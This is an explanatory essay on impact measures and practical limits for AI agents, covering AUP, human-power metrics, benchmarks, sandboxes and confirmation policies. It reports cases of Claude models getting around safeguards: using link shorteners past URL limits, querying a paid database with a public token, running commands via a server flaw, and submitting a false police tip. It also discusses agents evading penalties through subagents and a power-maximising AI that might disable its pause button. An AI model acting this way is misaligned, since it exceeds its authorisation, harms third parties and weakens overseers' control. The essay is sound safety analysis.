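In the small world with two vases and a door, breaking vase A scored 4/8 because the agent couldn't mend it. Suppose the agent learns to mend vases in one step. Relative reachability ignores gains, so learning this skill adds nothing to the score. The agent can now break both vases and still reach all eight states, so the undiscounted score is 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, breaking vase A scores about 0.045, the same as opening the door. But the score doesn't require the agent to mend the vases, and unless it does, their owner is left with the same broken vases as before.

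Penalties that measure the state of the world are less vulnerable to subagents. Armstrong and Levinstein's "Twenty billion questions" penalty compares facts such as air pressure and share prices, so a change counts the same whether the agent or a subagent caused it. Naiff and Goel note that a more powerful agent could have a larger impact under this penalty too, but they think power weakens this penalty less than it weakens reachability.

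How a penalty handles subagents still depends on the baseline. If the comparison world is one where the agent never acted, everything a subagent does remains a difference between the two worlds. Under stepwise inaction, the subagent's later work is part of the comparison world, so the penalty has to count that work when the agent creates the subagent. This requires a rollout long enough to show what the subagent will do. World-state measures also require someone to choose which facts to compare, a problem the inward view was meant to avoid.

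If a separate program calculated the penalty, the agent couldn't lower it by distorting its own model, but the agent might then gain by misleading that program. Even an accurate program would give the paperclip factory a penalty of zero, because the penalty is defined in a way that misses it.

### Turner's later variants

Turner tried to close these loopholes in a 2020 post on TurnTrout. He started from a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which is a fairly good stand-in for power. But a clever agent might find a way to become far better at its own task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same. He therefore changed the penalty in four steps:

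1. The agent's own task reward, $R$, replaces the auxiliary goal. An agent wants power in order to do better at $R$, so it can't gain useful power without this number rising.
2. The penalty leaves out reward that the agent collects immediately, and counts only changes in what it could collect later.
3. The denominator becomes the amount the agent would lose by waiting one step. The old denominator grew as the agent became more powerful, which made the penalty smaller.
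4. Only increases count, so the agent can use up an opportunity without penalty.

The result is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the state after action $a$ and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after a no-op. If the best action and the no-op both earn nothing immediately, the denominator is $\gamma$ times the numerator for that action. The best action then costs $\lambda/\gamma$, or roughly $\lambda$, however small the gain. An agent that heads straight for its goal pays this at every step, and one that takes a less ambitious route pays less.

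Turner tested the formula in Correction, the gridworld with the off switch. Agents using the simple one-step version of AUP had disabled the switch at any $\lambda$ up to 1. With the new version, they did so only up to 0.125, the weight at which eight penalties of $\lambda$ would cancel the reward of 1. The new version also doesn't penalize finishing the level in itself, which removes one conflict between the old penalty and the task. Turner left open whether the formula leads to mild behaviour in richer environments. He wanted catastrophic plans to score at least ten times as high as the most impactful plan a designer would accept, which is a condition on the gap between $\kappa$ and $m$.

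However, the new penalty doesn't cover ordinary side effects. Deleting the signing key doesn't make the storage agent better at freeing space later, so the penalty for deleting it is zero. Under the earlier penalty, which used random auxiliary goals, the loss had some chance of being counted.

Armstrong also found that the subagent problem remains after all four changes. $V_R$ is the most the agent could achieve, so an agent that can restrict its own future choices can keep $V_R$ low while the influence is held outside the agent. Turner replied, "I basically agree", and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. He was still hopeful because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable. No fix had yet worked for this one, but he considered that only weak evidence against the approach.

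Turner was more doubtful about using AUP in practice. In another post on TurnTrout, he saw a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula exists and wrote that he was "not that excited" about restraining advanced AI with impact measures. Competition encourages developers to drop safety measures that slow them down, and a single developer who sets the penalty too low can undo everyone else's caution. Limiting each agent separately may also not help if many agents together make the world worse. He valued the work most for making people less confused about power and impact. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, likewise offers AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

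Turner has since rejected, in a note added to these posts, their assumption that a reward function is the agent's goal. He now thinks rewards shape an AI during training without necessarily becoming what it pursues. This objection partly affects the ceiling $B/\lambda$. The ceiling requires only that the agent's behaviour earn at least as much penalised reward as doing nothing, whatever the agent's motives. But if the agent isn't pursuing that reward, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence that this condition will hold elsewhere.

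The subagent problem may never arise for less capable agents. A storage agent that can only move and delete files can't build up influence elsewhere, and the harm its operator fears is a loss, which still counts if another program causes it. For such an agent, a rule against losses may be enough to handle this problem. The experiments can't confirm this, because the agent in the gridworlds and SafeLife had nobody to hand influence to.

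### When the agent keeps its options and people lose theirs

A rule against losses still measures the agent's losses when it should measure people's. Suppose the storage agent, while tidying up access rights, locks the staff out of the company's archive but keeps its own access. Relative reachability would count almost no loss, because the agent can still reach every file and could restore everyone's access in one step.

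The obvious repair is to measure what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by the number of goals the person could achieve. A goal is a set of states that somebody might want, such as all states in which a report is finished. For each goal $g$, the AI estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that person $h$ would achieve it from state $s$. The AI doesn't guess which goal the person actually has. The person's power, in bits, is

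$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that each have a probability of one half, the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$ and the power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

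Suppose an employee could reliably complete any of 1,000 tasks, half of which require the archive. Losing access reduces her measured options by exactly 1 bit. The measure counts this loss even if the agent keeps its own access, and regardless of whether the agent or another system locked her out. It therefore includes the harm done through subagents that was otherwise missed, as long as the AI's model predicts that harm. It would also count the event that traumatises people but leaves AIs unaffected.

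Measuring a person's power still doesn't capture which goals matter most, because every goal has the same weight, as every state does in relative reachability. If a person needs a signing key for only one of her 1,000 tasks, losing it reduces her power by $\log_2(1000/999)$, about 0.0014 bits, however important that task is. Pain that leaves no lasting disability still counts as no loss of power.

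### A robot that fetches the key

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a gridworld with one robot and one person, who wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the person's goal. Its only reward was for increasing the person's power, and the measure counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. An AUP agent would have had no reason to help, and its penalty on gains might have discouraged it from opening the door. Because the test included only one person, it couldn't show what happens when people's interests conflict.

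The measure also needs a model of how people behave, and that model has a large effect on the results. In one calculation, the robot decides how many options to offer. A person with many options makes more mistakes, so beyond some point another option reduces the person's power. With a rationality parameter $\beta$, the best number is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

At $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers 19 options to a person with $\beta = 3$ but only 2 to a person with $\beta = 1$. If the robot underestimates someone's competence, it takes away choices the person could have handled well, and the score rises.

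The 2025 model deliberately makes some unrealistic assumptions about people. For example, it assumes that a person expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, because this gives the robot a reason to make clear commitments. The model's equations can also have more than one solution. In an example with one person and two states, the person's estimate of how well they will do affects how they act, which in turn affects how well they do. At one setting, the equations allow the person's chance of taking the better action to be 52%, 59% or 72%. A limit on people's power would then depend on which solution the program finds.

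### Adding people up

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms, which are explicit requirements such as treating everyone alike. Each person's power, $I_h$, has the same form as $W_h$, with discounting for delay. The power of a whole group is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. A further formula combines $P$ over future times and over uncertain outcomes, so that the AI prefers a steady and predictable level of power to one that swings.

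At $\xi = 1$, the value the 2025 paper uses, giving a second person more options can never make up for taking away one person's last choice between two options. With two people at 1 bit each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 however many options the other gains.

This protection fails with three people. If each has 1 bit, the sum is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to $1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25$, so the group's power goes up. The AI can therefore take away one person's only choice if two others go from two options to eight. Raising $\xi$ to 2 prevents this for up to three beneficiaries, but with four, such a trade is possible again.

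The two papers also list side effects that an AI maximising this kind of measure might have:

- It might give people false beliefs about one another, if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly.
- It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example through research that only it can understand.
- It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since people would permanently lose its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too.

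Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. This defence assumes that the measure is right, but they also warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. Operators most need the pause button when they suspect such an error.

### The bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. They measure a person's influence by empowerment, which here means how much information the person's next few actions carry about the state that follows. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits of empowerment if they lead to four different states, and 0 if they all lead to the same state. They say an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the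 whole run than with an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 rooms on a five-by-five grid, each with boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each type of assistant had 100 rooms, and the table shows the share in which it disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
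|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its objective didn't account for the bystander's options. In one room it stayed on the bystander's goal square. When it could freeze people, the goal-inferring assistant kept freezing the bystander near the user, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The other assistant froze the bystander less, possibly because it already expected the bystander to move at random, so more ability didn't always lead to more harm.

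Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss a bystander's loss of influence. A state may remain reachable because other agents bring it about, even if the bystander's own actions no longer affect whether it occurs.

The percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one room, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant doesn't move the box. A random assistant would sometimes move it, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the score would be zero, because the bystander would be just as trapped. Doing nothing is the better baseline for an outcome envelope, because the operator wants to limit the harm the agent does, not penalise it for failing to help.

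Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 rooms where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight but saw no objective way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

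### Preserving power without maximising it

An agent that maximises people's power has an open-ended goal of its own, and it may reorganise a company that only asked for 200 gigabytes of free space. A limit would instead let the agent do its task as long as it doesn't reduce people's power. Heitzig and Potham mention such a limit in one sentence, as a constraint that long-term power must not decrease or fall below its starting level. They warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and they analyse only the maximising version.

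The starting level would also be a poor choice of baseline, because people use up their own options all the time and the agent might interfere to stop them, as it did with the sushi. The comparison should instead be with what people could do if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_h \max\big(0,\; W_h(s') - W_h(s)\big)$$

This penalty counts each person's losses separately, so one person's gain can't offset another's loss. An idle agent incurs no penalty, as the ceiling requires. The agent also has no incentive to deceive people merely to raise their power, though it might still deceive them to complete its task if their measured power didn't fall. None of the three papers tests such a penalty.

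A penalty on the total loss of people's options would face a separate problem in any shared workplace. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 colleagues' only options are the same ten free rooms, and the assistant books one. Each colleague loses $\log_2(10/9)$, or about 0.15 bits, which adds up to about 3 bits. A person whose last two options are reduced to one loses only 1 bit, so any penalty weight that rules out this harm also rules out the booking.

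Using the largest individual loss instead of the sum reverses the order, because the booking then counts as 0.15 bits and the serious harm as 1 bit. If a successful task is worth 1 point and the agent can predict outcomes exactly, any $\lambda$ between 1 and about 6.6 allows the booking and rules out the harm. Limiting the probability of harm to 1% when outcomes are uncertain would require $\lambda = 100$, and the assistant could then book nothing. The largest loss is also the same whether one colleague or all twenty lose a last choice.

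## Limits on language-model agents in use today

Most AI agents that companies deploy today are language models that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email, changing a calendar or running a command. These models choose each step by generating text. They have no table of reachable states and no Q-functions for auxiliary goals, so an operator can't apply relative reachability or AUP to them directly. A separate program could score the impact of each step before the agent takes it, but this helps only if the score rises for the mistakes these agents make.

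### Finished tasks and unrequested changes

One kind of mistake is common even in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, measures it with SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user's request authorises. After a run, a program compares the list with the changes the agent made and counts whatever is left over as collateral damage:

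$$\text{CD} = W \setminus \left(A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}\right)$$

$W$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows one bookkeeping change, marking a message as read after handling it.

In one SABENCH task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint, and the ticket system contains an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on the ticket. SABENCH counts that comment as collateral damage, although some users would welcome it, because the benchmark measures whether the agent stayed within its authorisation and doesn't estimate harm.

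Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. They did worst on the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. They had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they changed something before asking. On the other tasks, they caused collateral damage in 8.4% of runs.

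Models with similar success rates caused collateral damage at very different rates. Qwen 3.5 Plus had a success rate of 90.5% and caused collateral damage in 25.9% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 85.6% and caused it in 5.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both had success rates of about 88%, but caused collateral damage in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively. An operator therefore learns little about a model's side effects from its success rate.

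These percentages depend on which changes count. Three outside annotators judged 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%.

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates of unsafe behavior in a harsher test, which had 1,312 tasks and ran 13 agents on simulated websites, phones and robots. The best agent finished 35.19% of its tasks without a safety violation. In 41% of runs where GPT-5 planned the steps of a simulated robot, it completed the task but did something unsafe. These are not everyday rates, because a language model had rewritten the tasks to provoke such risks.

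In that study, the phone agents looked fairly safe mainly because they got so little done. The safest avoided violations in 79% of runs but completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Some robot planners broke safety conditions during a task but still left the room in an acceptable state. One Qwen model met 74% of the conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9% of those that applied during it. A penalty on only the final deviation, like the one Griffin and colleagues proposed, would miss any violation that leaves no trace at the end.

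Agents have made similar mistakes on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a token or a fee to reach restricted data
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

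Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system flagged as spam. According to Anthropic, Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. In most of the other cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

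### Three actions and their scores

A small example shows which of these mistakes the two measures would register. Suppose an office agent works in a world with four yes-or-no facts: whether a report is on the shared drive, whether the company's signing key exists, whether Anna has received a certain email, and whether Ben has received it. This world has 16 possible states. The report has a backup, so the agent can restore it in one step, but the agent can't recreate the key or take back an email. At the start, the report and the key are in place, and neither Anna nor Ben has the email. The user has asked the agent to send it to Anna.

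For attainable utility, suppose there are four auxiliary goals, one for each fact. Each goal gives a point for every step that begins with its fact true. As with the vase and the door, at $\gamma = 0.9$ the report and key goals start with a value of 10 and the two email goals with a value of 9. The table gives the undiscounted relative reachability score and the average change in attainable utility.

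| Action | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the report, which has a backup | 0 | 0.25 |
| Delete the only copy of the key | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Email Anna, as the user asked | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Email Ben by mistake | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both measures distinguish well between deleting the report and deleting the key. Relative reachability assigns no penalty to deleting the report, and attainable utility assigns it a tenth of the penalty for deleting the key. Nobody had to specify which file has a backup, because the difference follows from what the agent can restore.

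The measures score sending an email differently. Under relative reachability, it is as serious as losing the key, because the agent can never return to a state in which the recipient hasn't received the email. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also classes sending an email as an action that the agent can't take back, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Attainable utility gives the email a low score because none of the four goals depends on anyone not having received it.

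However, each measure gives emailing Ben and emailing Anna the same score. The actions differ only in that the user named Anna, and neither formula includes the user's request. The scores therefore measure irreversibility, not the authorisation failures that SABENCH counts.

No penalty weight can make up for this. If the email to Anna earns a reward of 1, an agent with relative reachability sends no email when $\lambda$ is above 2. When $\lambda$ is below 2, only the task reward makes it prefer Anna to Ben, which doesn't help if the agent has misread the request. Likewise, when asked to forward one of Alice's two emails, the agent earns 0.5 on average if it guesses and 1 if it asks first. It sends one email either way, so the penalty is the same and gives it no extra reason to ask.

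A designer could add a fifth auxiliary goal that gives a point for every step in which Ben doesn't have the email. Emailing Ben would then change attainable utility by 2.2 on average, and emailing Anna would change it by only 0.2. But the next email may be meant for Ben instead, so somebody would have to revise the auxiliary goals for every request.

Impact measures may barely penalise an unauthorised action that changes almost nothing. Search Engine Journal describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, and used one to query the agency's database without paying. Reading the database doesn't change it, so the relative reachability penalty would be close to zero. AUP would penalise the query only if the data made some auxiliary goal easier.

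In another case, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and ran commands on it to complete a calculation. AUP penalizes gains in the ability to achieve other goals, and control of a second computer helps with many goals. But if AUP compared running the commands with waiting for one step, the difference would be small, as it was for the off switch, because the agent could still have used the flaw after waiting.

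### A penalty that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, Overman and Bayati keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the Q-functions with something a language-model agent can supply. The agent proposes a few candidate actions and gives each a utility, $U(s,a)$. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, then score the same actions. With $q_i$ as the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ as a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing, the penalty is

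$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. It doesn't need AUP's SCALE, because $\lambda_t$ changes during use and adapts to the units of the overseers' scores.

An overseer can read the user's request, so it can rate an email to Anna differently from an email to Ben. If it gives doing nothing (the baseline) 9 points out of 10, emailing Anna 9 and emailing Ben 2, the penalties for the two emails are 0 and 7. But the method also uses AUP's absolute value, so it penalises an action for being better than the baseline. If the overseer gives doing nothing 5 points, emailing Anna 9 and emailing Ben 1, both emails have a penalty of 4. The penalty separates good actions from bad ones reliably only if overseers rate the baseline about as highly as a good action.

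After each action, the system observes a loss, $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1. The operator decides what counts as a loss and sets a target, $\alpha$, for its average. The penalty weight then changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a full loss raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. One loss and nine harmless actions cancel out, which is exactly the target rate of 10%.

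The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After $t+1$ actions, the average loss is

$$\hat{R}_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

so it can be far above the target only if the weight has risen a long way. But the weight can't rise much beyond $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, the level from which the agent takes no harmful action. Above that level the losses stop, and each update lowers the weight again. The most it can overshoot is one adjustment, which gives

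$$\hat{R}_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose, provided the baseline action never causes a loss. That condition is similar to the first premise behind the ceiling $B/\lambda$. The threshold $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is at most $B/\kappa$, where $B$ is now the largest advantage of a single action over the baseline and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action.

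With $B = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the threshold is at most 2. If the weight starts at 0 and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, the bound on the average loss is $0.1 + 21/(t+1)$. The average loss is then at most 31% after 100 actions, 12.1% after 1,000, and 10.2% after 10,000.

The early losses can come one after another. Overman and Bayati construct a worst case in which the agent prefers a single harmful action to the baseline until the weight reaches the threshold. With the numbers above, the agent would take that action 23 times in a row before choosing the baseline. Starting with a higher weight avoids this but makes the agent more cautious.

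They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss counted ethical violations that the player could have avoided by choosing another option. These are the results for one game, with ten runs of 100 steps at each setting:

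| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 10% target, the penalty halved the violations. The reward fell by 5 points, less than the margin of 7 to 8 points the paper gives for each figure. In a second experiment, weaker models reviewed a coding agent's work, and the rate of bad outcomes again stayed close to the target.

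In the game, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every option before the player chose, and the option with the fewest served as the baseline. This made the problem easier than it is in deployment, where the operator often doesn't know which available action is safest.

### The loss somebody has to notice

The calibrated penalty works with real language models, but the operator has to define the loss, which means listing the harms. Impact measures were attractive because they didn't require such a list. If the storage agent's operator could write a check for lost signing keys, she could use it as a rule from the start and wouldn't need a penalty.

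She could define the loss more broadly to include every complaint from a customer or colleague. This would cover harms that nobody had listed, but only after they had happened and somebody had complained.

The overseers can also miss side effects outside their assigned topics. The argument that a disaster should affect most auxiliary goals at once doesn't apply to scores from language models prompted about honesty or fairness. Somebody chooses each overseer's topic, whereas nobody chose what the auxiliary goal in SafeLife should represent. If every overseer gives deleting a three-year-old folder the same score as doing nothing, $\Delta$ is 0 and the penalty can't prevent the deletion, whatever its weight. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty.

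Losses can also take a long time to be discovered. Claude submitted the false police tip on July 18, and according to the police, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss becomes known within $D$ steps, the bound rises by $D/(t+1)$. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, a delay of 72 days is 7,200 steps. The delay alone adds more than 10 percentage points to the bound until the agent has taken 72,000 actions, which takes almost two years.

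A search can miss some losses entirely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but left out the set containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Outside pressure may speed up such discoveries. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the affected parties and address such incidents.

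Those numbers also show why an average is a poor limit on rare disasters. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is less than one in a hundred million. A controller with a target of 1% would lower the penalty because this rate is so far below the target. Because losses are capped at 1, it would also react no more strongly to a catastrophe than to any other full loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

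The weight also falls while the agent's actions are harmless. With $\eta$ and $\alpha$ at 0.1, a hundred such actions lower it by 1, half the threshold in the example. An agent that has gone a long time without a dangerous opportunity therefore faces only a weak penalty at the next one. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would prevent this, because the weight could then never fall. By the same calculation, the agent could then cause at most 21 full losses in its lifetime. That might be acceptable for misdirected emails, but not for the loss of the company's only signing key.

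### Sandboxes and snapshots

Developers also use a simpler limit, the sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems, such as a copy of a website on a computer without internet access. It comes closest to a general limit on outcomes, because an agent can't damage a system it can't reach, and nobody has to predict how the damage would happen. However, an office agent in a sandbox can't send a real email, so developers use sandboxes mainly for tests and self-contained work such as programming.

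A sandbox also protects only to the extent that it is isolated. In all four cases of unauthorised access, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An action that would have been harmless in the simulation affected a real organisation. The same error would have caused an impact measure to misjudge the action's effects.

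Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another barrier, a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests for escapes and found that Claude had used various configuration errors, but none of them led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents in the October report.

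When an agent has to work on real data, an operator can take a snapshot first and roll back if something goes wrong. In the four-fact example, a snapshot would back up the signing key, so deleting the key would score 0 instead of 0.5. The operator doesn't have to know that the key matters, because the snapshot covers every file.

Restoring a snapshot of the workspace can't unsend an email. In SABENCH, 169 of the 337 runs with collateral damage had effects visible outside the workspace, so a rollback could have fully undone the damage in at most about half of them.

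### Approval before irreversible steps

A developer can make the agent ask before taking actions that a rollback can't undo. Kovalenko and Redchych label every tool as pure calculation, reading, writing, or destructive. Destructive tools delete data, reach other people, or move money, and the agent must propose using one and wait for the user to confirm.

This solves the problem with Anna and Ben in a way that neither impact measure can. The label on the email tool only has to mark emails as irreversible. The user then sees Ben's name in the proposal and rejects it.

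The label applies to the whole tool, though, so the user has to approve both deleting a report that has a backup and deleting the only copy of a key. A reachability score could help because it separates the two deletions, and it could spare the user the harmless request. It would not reduce the number of requests to approve emails.

There is good reason to concentrate checks on steps that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed where agents went wrong in simulated customer service. Each additional mistake in a step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds lowers an 80% chance of success to about 24%. Mistakes in other steps had little or no effect.

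*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a confirmation policy on 115 of its riskier tasks. The policy required three models to stop and ask before making any change visible outside the workspace, or any change to something the user hadn't named. Collateral damage fell by between 52% and 71%, and task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, collateral damage dropped from 18.3% to 5.2% of runs, and none of the remaining damage was visible outside the workspace. Task success probably fell partly because the test doesn't include the user's answer to the agent's question.

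The policy still left collateral damage in 5% to 12% of runs, because it was only an instruction in the prompt and the models didn't always follow it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are also only advisory, as Kovalenko and Redchych note. When they trained small models to ask for confirmation without showing them the labels, the models learned to rely on the names of particular tools and asked much less often with unfamiliar ones. An operator can set a firmer limit by having the software that runs the tools block each destructive call until a person approves it.

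### Written rules and their gaps

Written instructions are the easiest limit to set, but like caps on listed variables, they restrict only what they list. When Claude sent the false tip to the police, its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. The tip form had optional fields for a name and contact details, which Claude left blank.

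A rule that names the right action can also fail if the agent misjudges its situation. In another test that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before a form's final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An impact measure that relied on the agent's own predictions would have failed in the same way.

Even a limit enforced by software can fail to block what it was meant to block. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its fetching tools accept, to prevent unwanted actions such as injection attacks, which insert commands into a system through its input. Several Claude models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, ran into this limit and used free link-shortening services. The shortened addresses met the limit but led to the long addresses it was supposed to block.
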